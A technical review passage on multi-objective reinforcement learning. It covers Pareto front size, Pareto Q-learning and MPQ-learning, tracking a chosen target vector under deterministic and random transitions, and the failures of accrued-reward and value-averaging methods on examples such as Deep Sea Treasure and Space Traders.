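Mandow and colleagues identify a case in which the sets stay manageable. Suppose every episode lasts at most d steps, all rewards are whole numbers within a range of width R, nothing is random, and γ = 1. Each entry of a value vector can then take at most Rd + 1 values. If several vectors agree on all objectives but one, only the vector with the highest value on that objective can be undominated. With q objectives, the front therefore has at most (Rd + 1)^(q−1) vectors. For example, an agent that chooses between rewards of (1,0) and (0,1) at each of 20 steps has more than a million policies but only 21 value vectors.

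If any one of these conditions fails, the front can become very large. If the rewards double at every step, each of the 1,048,576 policies in the 20-step example has its own value vector. Every vector's entries add up to the same total, so none dominates another. A discount factor of one half has the same effect, and so does a 50% chance that the episode ends after each step. When episodes can go on indefinitely, even a task with one decision state can have infinitely many undominated vectors.

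A planner can avoid much of this if the user accepts randomization. In the doubling example, choosing at the start between the two extreme policies, with suitable probabilities, matches any vector on the front. Roijers and colleagues conclude in their survey that a user needs the full set of undominated deterministic policies only if the user wants a menu of policies, rules out randomizing, and may have a utility function that is not a weighted sum. The survey also describes a looser goal, an approximate front that contains, for every policy, a counterpart at most ε worse on each objective.

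Mandow and colleagues keep the full problem but round the vectors to a fixed precision in every round before pruning. Many nearly identical vectors then become the same vector. They tested this on a version of Deep Sea Treasure, a standard test in which a submarine trades the value of a treasure against the time it takes to reach it. In their version, the submarine moves right or down, and when both moves are possible it goes the wrong way 20% of the time. Using more columns of the grid makes the task larger. The table gives the number of vectors in the front at the start:

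| Columns | Exact | Precision 0.001 | Precision 0.02 | Precision 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 5 |
| 4 | 56 | 56 | 34 | 15 |
| 5 | 3,542 | 1,152 | 107 | 29 |
| 6 | 34,243 | 1,923 | 143 | 36 |
| 10 | over 96 hours | over 96 hours | 491 | 108 |

Without chance, the six-column task would have only six undominated vectors. The rounded fronts lie close to the exact ones. Researchers often measure a front by its hypervolume, the size of the region that its vectors dominate above some reference point. For six columns, the exact hypervolume is 252.6, and the coarsest rounding gives 253.0. The coarse figure is too high because rounding can move a vector above anything the agent can attain.

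Rounding helped much less in a task with cycles. Mandow and colleagues tested a grid where the agent could move in all four directions and 5% of its moves were random. The largest version they solved within 12 hours was five by five, and they had to round to whole units to do it.

The sets of vectors can grow for another reason when an agent learns from experience. Ordinary Q-learning updates its estimate for an action by mixing the old estimate with a new sample. Ruiz-Montiel, Mandow and Pérez-de-la-Cruz (2017), in *A Temporal Difference Method for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, explain that if sets replace numbers in this rule, two old vectors and two new ones combine into four, and the next update can turn those into eight. Most of the combinations are meaningless because they average the old estimate for one policy with a sample for another. Their algorithm, MPQ-learning, links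 each vector to the vector in the next state that supports it, so the agent mixes only estimates for the same policy. When a supporting vector becomes dominated, the algorithm deletes the vectors that relied on it.

### Tasks that never end

MPQ-learning still assumes that episodes end. Without an end or a discount factor, total rewards can grow without limit. Discounting would keep them finite, but d'Almeida and Mossé object that it changes the trade-offs the user sees. At γ = 0.9, a reward 20 steps away counts for about 12% of its value. Their method therefore leaves rewards undiscounted, splits the endless task into trajectories of limited length, and stores each trajectory's length and average reward per step.

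During learning, the agent compares unfinished estimates, and one may dominate another only because of how the agent computed them. If the agent prunes the dominated estimate, it may discard a good policy. d’Almeida and Mossé call this spurious domination and find three sources of it.

The first is a difference in length. A ten-step trajectory worth (5,5) dominates a three-step trajectory worth (3,3), though the shorter one yields twice as much reward per step. They treat length as an additional objective during learning. When rewards are positive, a longer trajectory counts as worse on this objective, so the agent keeps the short one until it can compare them fairly.

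Uneven experience can also cause errors, because the agent's estimates for rare transitions approach their true values more slowly than those for transitions it visits often, and may look dominated in the meantime. The method keeps a separate running average of the immediate reward for each state and action, so the reward estimates can converge regardless of which trajectories the agent is pruning.

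The third source concerns stationary policies. A loop that gives a small reward on each pass can continue forever, but an agent that has not recognized it as a loop counts the reward from only a few passes. A finite trajectory with a larger total may then dominate it. The method labels segments of trajectories and checks whether a trajectory loops back on itself. If it does, the method records the loop's return and length and passes them back to every trajectory that leads into the loop.

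d’Almeida and Mossé tested these remedies by switching them off one at a time in Deep Sea Treasure. They made the task endless by sending the submarine back to the start after each treasure. Each run had 10,000 steps, and they averaged the results over 20 random seeds. With every remedy in place, the hypervolume leveled off after about 1,000 steps. Without the separate reward estimates, learning became less stable and the hypervolume was significantly lower. Without loop detection, the hypervolume for stationary policies stayed near zero.

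Removing the length objective made no visible difference. The task already penalizes the submarine for every step, so its ordinary rewards reflect the length of a trip, and the experiment doesn't show whether the length objective helps in tasks without such a penalty. The experiment is also an easy test of endless tasks in general, because only one trip, worth (8.2, −3), has an optimal average reward, and the hypervolume cannot rise further once the agent has learned it.

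In the same experiments, nonstationary policies recovered the whole front of the treasure task, while stationary ones recovered only the part that an agent with fixed weights could also have found. d'Almeida and Mossé also ran an agent that had learned the sets but picked at random among the undominated actions in each state, without using their method's table to follow a single trajectory. Many of the resulting policies were dominated.

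## Following one chosen policy in Pareto Q-learning

Once an agent has computed the Pareto front at the starting state, a user can pick one vector from it as the target vector. In each state, the agent then has to work out which undominated action belongs to the policy that achieves this vector.

*Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning using Sets of Pareto Dominating Policies* (Van Moffaert and Nowé, 2014) introduced Pareto Q-learning, which learns the sets from experience, and a procedure for following any vector in them. The paper illustrates the need for this procedure with an 8×8 grid that has three undominated paths. An agent that accepts any undominated move can follow part of one path and then part of another, and the resulting route is dominated.

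### What the agent stores

Q-learning mixes old estimates with new samples. This works for sets of vectors only if the agent knows which vector in its old set corresponds to which vector in the next state's set.

Van Moffaert and Nowé considered giving matching vectors the same label, but the sets change while the agent is learning. If the agent tries a new action in the next state, a vector with no match may appear there. If better estimates show that a labeled vector is dominated, it disappears from its set, and the agent can no longer use it to update the matching vector. Early in learning, the same vector can switch between dominated and undominated many times, and each time the agent loses what it had learned about that vector.

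Pareto Q-learning avoids the matching problem by storing two things separately for each state s and action a. R(s,a) is the average immediate reward vector, and ND(s,a) is the set of undominated vectors available in the state that the action leads to. The agent computes the Q-set only when it needs it, by adding R(s,a) to every discounted vector in ND(s,a):

$$Q(s,a) = R(s,a) \oplus \gamma\, ND(s,a)$$

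After taking action a for the n-th time, receiving the reward **r** and arriving in state s′, the agent makes two updates:

$$R(s,a) \leftarrow R(s,a) + \frac{\mathbf{r} - R(s,a)}{n}, \qquad ND(s,a) \leftarrow \mathrm{Prune}\Bigl(\bigcup_{a'} Q(s',a')\Bigr)$$

For example, if the rewards from four visits average (1,0) and the fifth visit gives (2,0), the average becomes (1.2,0). The agent averages only the rewards and replaces the set of future vectors outright, so it never has to pair old vectors with new ones, and the average can settle while the set is still changing. Van Moffaert and Nowé argue that the method should converge because White's set-valued equation and an average of rewards both converge, but they do not prove that it does.

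The agent also needs a rule for choosing actions while it learns, and Van Moffaert and Nowé tried three. The first favors the action whose Q-set has the largest hypervolume, the second favors the action that contributes the most undominated vectors, and the third picks at random among the undominated actions. All three include some random exploration. The third rule did slightly better in the end, because the other two kept favoring certain parts of the task and stopped updating some of the vectors. Picking any undominated action therefore worked well for exploration, although it can produce a dominated policy when the agent is carrying out a user's choice.

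This version of Pareto Q-learning found all ten undominated vectors on Deep Sea Treasure. Ordinary Q-learning with ten different sets of fixed weights found only the two extremes: a treasure worth 1 after one step and a treasure worth 124 after 19 steps.

### Tracking by subtraction

Keeping the immediate reward separate also makes it easy to follow a policy. When transitions are deterministic, the agent proceeds as follows:

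1. Take an action whose Q-set contains the target vector.
2. Subtract that action's average immediate reward from the target.
3. Divide the remainder by γ. The result is the target for the next state.
4. Repeat from step 1 in the next state until the episode ends.

If **V** is the current target, the next one is therefore

$$\mathbf{V}' = \frac{\mathbf{V} - R(s,a)}{\gamma}$$

Van Moffaert and Nowé give an example without discounting. The only action in the first state gives a reward of (0.2, 0), and the three actions in the second state give (0.9, 0.5), (2.0, 0.4) and (0, 0.6). If a user wants a total of (2.2, 0.4), the agent still needs (2.0, 0.4) after the first action, and only one of the second-state actions provides it.

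In the souring tree, if the user picks (3,3), the agent takes it immediately. If the user picks (5,1), the agent finds that vector in the Q-set for moving on. Moving on gives no reward, so the target is still (5,1) in the second state, and the agent takes (5,1) rather than (2,2).

If moving on gives a reward of (1,0) and γ is 0.9, the Q-set of moving on is {(5.5, 0.9), (2.8, 1.8)}. An agent with the target (5.5, 0.9) moves on, subtracts (1,0) to get (4.5, 0.9), and divides by 0.9 to get (5,1).

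The procedure works because every vector in a Q-set is the immediate reward plus γ times some vector in the next state. If the target is in the Q-set, the remainder must be in the next state's set, so the agent always finds a match. Applying the formula repeatedly gives

$$\mathbf{V}_0 = R_0 + \gamma\mathbf{V}_1 = R_0 + \gamma R_1 + \gamma^{2}\mathbf{V}_2 = \dots$$

so the rewards along the way add up to the original target. The user makes one choice, among whole policies, and after that the agent only looks for matches.

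The agent can't rely on exact matches while its estimates are still changing, so Van Moffaert and Nowé let it take the action with the smallest Manhattan distance (the sum of the absolute differences on each objective) to the target. An open-source implementation, MORL-Baselines' *Pareto Q-Learning*, includes a tracking function with an adjustable tolerance, set to 0.001 by default.

### Links and labels

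In MPQ-learning, Ruiz-Montiel and colleagues use links to match vectors during learning, and the same links let the agent follow a policy without subtraction. Each vector in an action's Q-set has a list of pairs (s′, i), one for each next state the agent has seen after taking that action. The pair (s′, i) means that if the agent arrives in s′, it should continue with the i-th vector there. The user chooses a vector once, at the start. In every later state, the agent looks up the linked vector and takes the action it belongs to.

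Because the list has an entry for each possible next state, it also covers chance. For the chance tree, a fully trained agent would hold these links:

| Vector before the toss | Linked vector after heads | Linked vector after tails |
|---|---|---|
| (5,5) | (10,0) | (0,10) |
| (7,2) | (10,0) | (4,4) |
| (2,7) | (4,4) | (0,10) |
| (4,4) | (4,4) | (4,4) |

The vector (4,4) in the last row stays in the action's own set, but the agent leaves it out of the front it shows the user.

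If learning stopped too early, a link can point to a vector that the agent has since found to be dominated and removed. Ruiz-Montiel and colleagues then let the agent choose again from the undominated vectors in its current state. This lets the agent continue, but fresh choices of this kind cause the original problem. In the souring tree, an agent that lost its link to (5,1) could choose (2,2).

Ruiz-Montiel and colleagues tested MPQ-learning on four versions of Deep Sea Treasure, comparing it with Q-learning run repeatedly under different weights. On the original version, MPQ-learning needed about 1.26 million steps on average to learn all ten vectors, while the weighted method needed 1.07 million to learn the two it could reach. On a version where the weighted method can reach all ten vectors, MPQ-learning took 6.3 million steps and the weighted method took 15.6 million. None of the four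 versions has random transitions, which MPQ-learning's links are designed to handle. They left that test for later work.

Links can also cause problems during learning. Mandow and Pérez-de-la-Cruz, in *Pruning Dominated Policies in Multiobjective Pareto Q-learning*, give an example with a single decision. The agent can go straight to the exit, for a total of (−2,1), or first take a loop that adds (−1,0), which is worse. All estimates start at zero and move a tenth of the way to their target at each update, so after one visit each the direct route stands at (−0.2, 0.1) and the route with one loop at (−0.12, 0.01). The loop looks better on the first objective because its estimate does not yet include most of the penalty. The next pass adds a vector for looping twice, linked to the vector for looping once, and so on. When the estimates eventually show that looping once is dominated, the agent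 deletes that vector. The vectors that depend on it are left with broken links, and they may come back later.

Mandow and Pérez-de-la-Cruz change the method so that it keeps dominated vectors but suspends them, along with everything linked to them. The agent goes on updating suspended vectors but builds nothing new on them. In a six-column treasure task, the change cut the average number of training steps from about 50,000 to 18,400. It also used more memory, as the largest number of vectors stored rose from about 7,800 to 30,700.

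d'Almeida and Mossé build on the same idea for tasks that never end. Their agent gives each vector a label, which they call a color, and a "policy tracking table" records what to do next. Given the state, the action, the color and the state the agent has just reached, the table returns the next action and the next color. In their grid, where policies worth (4,1) and (1,4) share a first move to the right, the agent stores that move twice, in red for (4,1) and in dark blue for (1,4). If the user picks (4,1), the agent moves right with the color red. The table then tells it to move right again with the color orange, and after that to move down with the color yellow.

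The table takes the next state as an input, so it can store a different continuation after heads and after tails. However, the procedure that fills it creates a new color for each link to one vector in one next state, and never combines vectors from several next states. In the chance tree, it would make separate entries for (10,0) and (0,10) but not their average, (5,5). d'Almeida and Mossé tested the method only on a version of Deep Sea Treasure without chance.

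### Random transitions

If an action can lead to several states, subtraction no longer gives the agent a target it can use. The remainder, which Roijers and colleagues call **N**, is an average over the possible next states:

$$\mathbf{N} = \frac{\mathbf{V} - R(s,a)}{\gamma} = \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\,\mathbf{v}_{s'}$$

The agent may be unable to attain **N** in any next state, just as (5,5) is unavailable after either outcome of the toss in the chance tree. It has to split **N** into one target for each possible next state, here (10,0) after heads and (0,10) after tails.

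Roijers and colleagues write this as a minimization problem. For each next state sᵢ, the agent picks a vector **v**ᵢ from the Q-sets available there, so that the weighted average comes as close as possible to **N**:

$$\underset{\mathbf{v}_1,\dots,\mathbf{v}_n}{\arg\min}\;\Bigl\lVert\, \mathbf{N} - \sum_{i} T(s_i \mid s,a)\,\mathbf{v}_i \Bigr\rVert$$

Suppose there are A actions, each Q-set has at most P vectors, and an action can lead to at most X states. The agent then has up to AP options in each next state, and up to (AP)^X combinations in all. In the chance tree there are two actions with one vector each and two next states, which makes (2·1)² = 4 combinations:

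| After heads | After tails | Average | Distance from (5,5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (10,0) | (0,10) | (5,5) | 0 |
| (4,4) | (4,4) | (4,4) | 1.41 |
| (10,0) | (4,4) | (7,2) | 3.61 |
| (4,4) | (0,10) | (2,7) | 3.61 |

The second-closest combination is the dominated policy, and the other two are on the Pareto front. A search that accepts a near match can therefore produce the dominated policy, which is the failure tracking is supposed to prevent.

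When rewards are random, the agent must subtract the average reward from its target, not the reward it just received. Suppose an action gives a reward of (2,0) or (0,0) with equal probability. The target includes the average, (1,0), so the remainder should be the same whichever reward the agent receives.

Van Moffaert and Nowé extended Pareto Q-learning to random transitions, although Roijers and colleagues describe it as a method applied only to deterministic ones. In the extension, the agent counts how often each next state follows an action and uses the frequencies to combine vectors from different next states. This gives it the information about other branches that, as Vamplew and colleagues showed, methods without a model of the transitions lack.

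Van Moffaert and Nowé tested this version in a grid called the Pyramid, where 5% of moves go in a random direction and the final reward is the position of the exit the agent reaches. They tracked targets by closest match, without splitting them, and the average return over repeated runs approached the target. This seems to conflict with the chance tree. The method probably worked in the Pyramid because a random move shifts the agent by only one cell, and neighboring cells offer nearly the same vectors, so the closest match is about right wherever the agent lands. In the chance tree, the two branches offer very different vectors.

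### Experiments with two random problems

In 2021 Roijers and colleagues compared several ways of solving the minimization problem. Their basic method is a local search. The agent starts with a random vector for each next state. It then changes one vector at a time whenever the change brings the average closer to **N**, and stops when no single change helps.

In the chance tree, a search that starts from (4,4) on both branches stops at that dominated policy, because changing either choice alone moves the average to (7,2) or (2,7), which is further from (5,5). From (7,2), the search reaches (5,5) if it checks tails first but (4,4) if it checks heads first. A search with a random start and a random order therefore succeeds half the time. Ten independent restarts would all fail about once in a thousand attempts.

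Besides a single search, Roijers and colleagues tried restarting from new random combinations and keeping the best result. In another variant, they changed each choice with a probability of 30% and searched again. They also trained a small neural network, with three hidden layers of 16, 8 and 4 units, to predict the right vector for the next state from the remainder, the state, the action and the next state. The training data came from the planner, which records which future vectors it combines to make each new one as it solves the set-valued equation.

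They used two randomly generated problems, each with two objectives:

| | First problem | Second problem |
|---|---|---|
| States | 10 | 20 |
| Actions | 2 | 3 |
| Possible next states per action | 4 | 7 |
| Vectors stored for the starting state | 1,563 | 284 |
| Vectors stored in total | 19,208 | 7,971 |

For each problem they picked one undominated target at random, let every method follow it in 200 roll-outs (complete runs from the start), and averaged the returns. The error is the smallest number that, added to every objective of the average return, makes it at least as good as the target. The times are in seconds per roll-out:

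| Method | Error, first problem | Time, first problem | Error, second problem | Time, second problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 0.052 | 0.1 | 0.041 | 0.1 |
| Single local search | 0.231 | 5.7 | 0.404 | 4.2 |
| Restarted search | 0 | 15.2 | 0.317 | 7.1 |
| Search with altered choices | 0.093 | 14.9 | 0.367 | 6.7 |

The errors on the first problem are for five iterations of the repeated searches according to the paper's text, but ten according to the table caption. Five is more likely, because both repeated searches reached an error of 0 at ten iterations, according to the text. The running times for that problem are for ten iterations.

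Even after 25 iterations, both repeated versions were still far behind the network on the second problem. Roijers and colleagues suggest that the first problem was easier because its larger sets contain more combinations that come close to the target. The number of next states also matters. Based on the average number of vectors per action, the search faces roughly 10¹³ combinations at each step in the first problem and 10¹⁸ in the second, even though the second has fewer vectors.

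Two problems with one target each are weak evidence for ranking the methods in general. An error of 0 doesn't prove that the agent followed the target exactly. Because the planner stopped after finitely many rounds and all rewards were positive, the stored vectors were slightly too low, so an agent could deviate slightly from its intended policy and still reach them. The running times exclude planning and network training.

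The experiment also overstates the need for the search. The agent has to search only if the planner has discarded its records of which vectors it combined, the same records that trained the network. Keeping one link for each vector and next state would take about 77,000 entries for the first problem and 56,000 for the second, which a computer can easily store. In an endless task, the links become exact only once the sets have stopped changing, because each round of planning builds on the vectors from the previous round. A network becomes more attractive when the sets are too large to store.

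### Later work on splitting the target

Constrained reinforcement learning, in which an agent maximizes one reward while keeping a cost within a budget, leads to a similar problem. McMahan (2024), in *Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*, reverses the task, so that the agent minimizes the cost while meeting a demand v for total reward. In each state the agent picks an action and commits to a demand for every possible next state, such that

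$$r(s,a) + \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, v_{s'} \ge v$$

When the agent arrives in a state, it adopts the demand it has set for that state. The splitting thus happens during planning, and the agent only has to remember its current demand.

In the chance tree, let the first objective be the reward and the negative of the second be the cost. A demand of 5 forces the agent to ask for 10 after heads, because taking (4,4) there would bring the average reward to at most 4. It can then ask for 0 after tails and take (0,10), the option with the lowest cost, which gives an average of (5,5). Unlike a distance, a demand does not penalize a policy for doing better than required.

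Choosing the demands is hard in general. Even if the agent can demand only zero or one fixed amount in each next state, finding the lowest-cost combination that meets the required total is the knapsack problem, which is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case efficiently. McMahan's algorithm finds an approximate solution. It chooses the demand for one next state at a time and rounds the running total of what has been promised. Many combinations then have the same rounded total, and the algorithm needs to keep only the lowest-cost one for each total. It therefore runs in polynomial time, with an error that the user can make as small as desired.

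The guarantee covers one reward and one constraint, which corresponds to two objectives. McMahan notes that even approximation becomes intractable with more than one constraint of the kind studied. The result therefore doesn't apply to an agent that must meet targets on three or more objectives.

If the agent may randomize, every vector on the front is optimal for some fixed weights, so the agent can apply those weights on every branch instead of searching. It has to take care only with ties. In the chance tree, the weights for a target of (6, 3.5) are 0.6 and 0.4. Under these weights, (10,0) is the best choice after heads, but (0,10) and (4,4) both score 4 after tails. The agent hits the target if it picks each of them half the time.

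For discounted tasks of this kind, Feinstein, Kováčová and colleagues (2026) prove in *Multi-objective Markov Decision Process* that the agent can choose an attainable vector separately for each next state, and that some randomized policy attains the resulting average. The agent can do so by remembering which next state came up and following the policy chosen for it. They then use a 2006 theorem by Chatterjee, Majumdar and Henzinger to replace this memory-based policy with one that depends only on the time and the current state.

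In the task with two rooms and a shared final state, an agent that remembers the coin can attain (4.5, 2). An agent without memory can attain the same vector by collecting (5,0) after heads and always tossing another coin to choose between (4,0) and (0,4) at the end, although the individual outcomes differ.

The replacement works for one starting state at a time. Another example from Feinstein and colleagues has two states, and the agent's actions do not affect the transitions between them. Each action adds one unit to one of two costs. At γ = 0.9, the agent can get (10,0) from the first state by always taking the first action, and (0,10) from the second state by always taking the second. No single policy that depends only on time and state achieves both, because an agent in the first state at a later step would need to know where it started.

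## Accrued rewards and return-conditioned policies

To follow a target vector exactly, an agent may have to store sets of vectors or links for every state, and these soon become too large. Two alternatives need less memory. The agent can keep a running total of its rewards and judge each action by the final total it is likely to produce, or it can use a neural network, trained on past episodes, to pick the actions that led to the return it wants.

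### Adding accrued reward to the state

*Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning With Augmented States Requires Rewards After Deployment* (Vamplew and Foale, 2026) gives a two-step example. The first step gives a reward of (4,0) or (0,4) with equal probability, and the agent then chooses between (4,0) and (0,4). The user's utility u is the smaller of the two final totals. An agent that remembers the first reward can choose the other one and finish with (4,4), for a utility of 4 every time. An agent that sees only the current state chooses wrongly half the time and finishes with (8,0) or (0,8), so its utility averages 2.

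Researchers call the current state combined with the accrued reward an augmented state. Vamplew, Watkins and colleagues (2024), in *Issues with Value-Based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, set out a version of Q-learning that uses it. The agent starts each episode with an accrued reward **P** of zero and stores one expected future reward vector **Q** for each action in each augmented state. At step t it proceeds as follows:

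1. For each action, estimate the return of the whole episode as **P** + γᵗ**Q**.
2. Apply u to each estimate and take the action with the highest result, apart from occasional exploration.
3. After receiving the reward **r**, add γᵗ**r** to **P**.
4. Find the best action in the next state by the same rule, and move the old estimate toward **r** plus γ times that action's vector.

The choice in step 2 is therefore

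$$a^{*} = \underset{a}{\arg\max}\; u\bigl(\mathbf{P} + \gamma^{t}\,\mathbf{Q}(s_t, \mathbf{P}, \gamma^{t}, a)\bigr)$$

The augmented state includes γᵗ because the best choice can depend on the time even when the accrued reward is the same. Suppose γ = 0.5, the agent has accrued (2,0), u is again the smaller of the two totals, and the future options are worth (0,8) and (3,6). After one step, these options lead to totals of (2,4) and (3.5,3), so the agent should take the second. After two steps, they lead to (2,2) and (2.75,1.5), so it should take the first.

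The agent has to keep measuring its rewards after training, even if it has stopped learning. Vamplew and Foale note that this can be a serious obstacle for robots, whose designers may use motion capture or thermal cameras to compute rewards during training and then deploy the robot without them. They suggest learning a model to predict the reward for each transition. In their example, however, the model would predict (2,2) for the first step, which doesn't tell the agent what to choose next. If a different first action guaranteed a total of (3,3), an agent that can't observe its rewards should take it. Vamplew and Foale therefore recommend training the agent on the predicted rewards from the start.

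### Which choices the memory affects

Accrued reward **P** does not change which actions an agent permits if it compares options only by Pareto dominance. If **x** and **y** are the future vectors of two options, then **P** + γᵗ**x** dominates **P** + γᵗ**y** exactly when **x** dominates **y**, because adding the same vector to both sides and multiplying by a positive number preserve every inequality. In Vamplew and Foale's example, an agent that has received (4,0) can finish with (8,0) or (4,4), and neither dominates the other.

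The accrued reward **P** also doesn't change which option has the highest weighted sum, since it adds the same amount, **w**·**P**, to every score. It changes a choice only if the agent has a nonlinear utility function or a target vector. With a target **V**₀, the agent still needs (**V**₀ − **P**)/γᵗ from step t onward. Tracking by subtraction computes this same vector one step at a time.

A utility function also removes the gaps in the agent's preferences, which protects the agent in the souring tree. Suppose u is the smaller of the two totals. In the second state, the agent would prefer (2,2) to (5,1). Once it learns this, it values moving on at (2,2), so it takes (3,3) at the first step. The accrued reward is zero throughout, so it doesn't affect these choices.

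### Average utility and the utility of an average

When returns are random, users can apply a utility function in two ways. Writing **G** for the total reward of an episode, they can maximize either

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[u(\mathbf{G})\bigr] \qquad\text{or}\qquad u\bigl(\mathbb{E}[\mathbf{G}]\bigr)$$

The expected scalarised return is the average utility of the outcomes, which suits a one-off medical treatment. The scalarised expected return is the utility of the average outcome, which suits repeated deliveries. Suppose utility in the chance tree is the smaller of the two totals. Always taking (4,4) then scores 4 on both measures. Taking (10,0) after heads and (0,10) after tails has an expected scalarised return of 0, but its average outcome is (5,5), so its scalarised expected return is 5.

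Conditioning on accrued reward is enough, in principle, for a user who wants the highest average utility. Average utility over all episodes is the sum of each branch's average utility, weighted by the branch's probability, so the agent can make the best choice in each branch separately. The resulting policy may still have a dominated value vector, as always taking (4,4) does, but this user doesn't judge policies by their value vectors. The utility of the average return can't be split up this way, because u applies only after the branches are combined.

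The learning rule above is not guaranteed to maximize either quantity. It applies u to the rewards collected so far in the episode plus the average of possible future rewards. This can fail users who care about averages across episodes, because the rule ignores the other branches, as well as users who care about single episodes, because it averages the future before applying u.

### Convergence to a dominated policy

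The Space Traders problem of Vamplew and colleagues shows the first kind of loss. The user wants the quickest policy whose probability of success is above 0.88, and the agent settles on one worth (0.9, −19.9) when (0.9, −14.5) is available. The outward routes and the policies they lead to are:

| Outward route | Chance of arriving | Average time | Value with a direct return | Value with an indirect return |
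|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect | 1 | 12 | (0.9, −19.9) | (1, −22) |
| Direct | 0.9 | 5.5 | (0.81, −12.61) | (0.9, −14.5) |
| Teleporter | 0.85 | 0 | (0.765, −6.715) | (0.85, −8.5) |

The agent gets its reward for success only when the ship is home, so when it reaches the other planet it has accrued zero reward for success, whichever route it took. The time it has accrued does depend on the route, but that time is added equally to every return option, and the threshold doesn't apply to time. The agent therefore picks the direct return whichever way it came, and only the indirect outward route passes the threshold when combined with a direct return.

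The missing information is about the ships that never arrive. If the agent goes out directly, it loses 10% of its ships on the way, so the overall probability of success stays at 0.9 only if the return is perfectly safe. But the agent makes its choice at the planet, in an episode where the outward trip succeeded, and the accrued reward describes only that episode. The chance tree has the same problem because the accrued reward is zero on both branches.

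The same mistake can lead an agent to a worse policy even where no policy dominates another. In the planning example by Bryce and colleagues, which Vamplew and colleagues reproduce, a first action costs 1 and leads to a rare branch with probability 0.2 or a common one with probability 0.8. In the rare branch, the agent can succeed for certain at a cost of 50, or half the time at a cost of 10. In the common branch, it can succeed 75% of the time at a cost of 30, or give up at no cost. The user wants the lowest-cost plan that succeeds at least 60% of the time. An agent that applies the 60% minimum separately in each branch has an average cost of 35 and succeeds 80% of the time. Switching to the lower-cost option in the rare branch would reduce the average cost to 27 and still succeed 70% of the time.

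Switching to average utility would make the Space Traders agent consistent, but the agent would then have to meet the threshold in every episode, and only the policy with value (1, −22) does that. Randomizing works better. A policy that takes the teleporter out in 65% of episodes and the indirect route out in the rest, and always returns indirectly, has value (0.9025, −13.225). This dominates even (0.9, −14.5), which is undominated only among deterministic policies.

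### Attempts to repair the rule

Ding, Vamplew and colleagues (2024), in *An Empirical Investigation of Value-Based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Environments*, tested the accrued-reward rule and three alternatives on Space Traders. Each method had 20 training runs of 20,000 episodes. In one set of runs the learning rate stayed constant, and in another it fell steadily to zero, which reduces the noise in the final estimates. The table shows how many of the 20 runs ended with the policy worth (0.9, −14.5):

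| Method | Constant learning rate | Falling learning rate |
|---|---|---|
| Accrued reward | 1 | 0 |
| Accrued reward with redesigned rewards | 10 | 20 |
| Accrued reward with statistics from other episodes | 15 | 20 |
| Choosing a whole policy at the start | 14 | 20 |

The basic rule ended at the dominated policy in 13 runs with a constant learning rate and in all 20 with a falling rate. The falling rate gave better estimates, so improving the estimates made the error more consistent.

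Noise in the agent's estimates is a separate problem, and the threshold makes it worse. Going directly both ways succeeds 81% of the time, but after a run of lucky trips the agent's estimate sometimes rose above the 0.88 threshold, and the agent judged this policy the best. With a weighted sum, a small error in the estimates can cause only a small loss, because the agent confuses only actions with similar scores.

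The redesigned rewards gave the agent −1 on the success objective whenever it lost a ship, and the threshold was lowered to 0.76 to match. In this version, **P** adds up average rewards instead of those actually received, so an agent that goes out directly arrives with −0.1 for success. Returning directly would bring its total to 0.7, below the threshold, so it chooses the indirect return. But this choice depends on the layout of the task. When Ding and colleagues added one intermediate state to the direct outward route, the agent again arrived with zero for success, and none of the 20 runs found the right policy.

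The third method, MOSS, estimates how often the agent reaches each state and what it earns in the episodes that miss it. If p is the probability of reaching the state and **E** is the average return of the episodes that don't, the agent judges each action by

$$\mathbf{U}(a) = p\,\bigl(\mathbf{P} + \mathbf{Q}(a)\bigr) + (1-p)\,\mathbf{E}$$

With exact estimates, this recovers the values of whole policies. A ship that goes out directly arrives 90% of the time with an accrued reward of (0, −6) and is otherwise lost with (0, −1). Returning directly then has an expected value of 0.9 × (0.9, −13.9) + 0.1 × (0, −1) = (0.81, −12.61), and returning indirectly has an expected value of (0.9, −14.5).

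MOSS failed when Ding and colleagues swapped the travel times of the two legs. The best policy was then to go out indirectly and return directly, which yields (0.9, −15.5), but all 20 runs with a falling learning rate ended at the dominated outcome (0.9, −18.7). The researchers attribute this to the agent's exploratory trips, which sometimes fail. The agent counts those failures when it estimates how often it reaches the planet, so a direct return looks too risky even after a risk-free outward trip.

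Even with exact statistics, MOSS would also fail in the chance tree. Suppose u is the smaller total and the agent currently takes (4,4) on both branches. After heads, MOSS would give (10,0) the value (7,2) and (4,4) the value (4,4), so the agent would stay with (4,4). The same happens after tails. The agent knows what it does on the other branch, but it can reach (5,5) only by changing both choices together.

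In the last method, the agent picks one of the nine deterministic policies at the start of each episode and follows it to the end, so it makes no new choice at the planet. This always worked once the estimates were accurate, which is strong evidence that choosing afresh at each step caused the failure. The method is impractical in larger problems because there are too many policies: three actions and 20 states give about 3.5 billion. In the journal version of the study, Ding, Vamplew and colleagues (2025) also discuss K-learning, a method by Vincent that bases each choice on the whole trajectory so far. It finds the right policy in most runs, but its table grows exponentially with the number of states.

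### Value function interference

An agent that stores average vectors can also fail users who care about each episode. Vamplew, Watkins and colleagues call this value function interference. In their three-objective example, utility is twice the first objective minus the product of the other two. One action pays (7, −1, −5) or (7, −5, −1) with equal probability, and another always pays (8, −3, −3). The first action always yields a utility of 9, and the second yields 7. But the agent stores the first action's average, (7, −3, −3), which has a utility of 5, so it chooses the second action.

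The agent had 100 training trials of 500 episodes each for every combination of learning rate and exploration rate. At learning rates up to 0.7, all but one trial ended with the wrong action. The agent did well only at very high learning rates, where its estimate stays close to the most recent reward instead of settling at the average. A 2025 workshop paper co-written by Paolo Viappiani proposes algorithms that learn the distribution of returns, which lets an agent apply the utility function to each possible result before averaging. This addresses interference, but it doesn't help a user who wants (5,5) on average in the chance tree.

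Interference can occur even in a deterministic environment. In a second task, the agent first moves to state B or state C. In B it chooses between (7, −1, −5) and (7, −5, −1), and in C between (8, −3, −3) and a much worse option. The two choices in B have equal utility, so the agent follows the usual rule and picks between them at random. It therefore learns an average value of (7, −3, −3) for moving to B, and goes to C because (8, −3, −3) is better. Either option in B would have given it a utility of 9.

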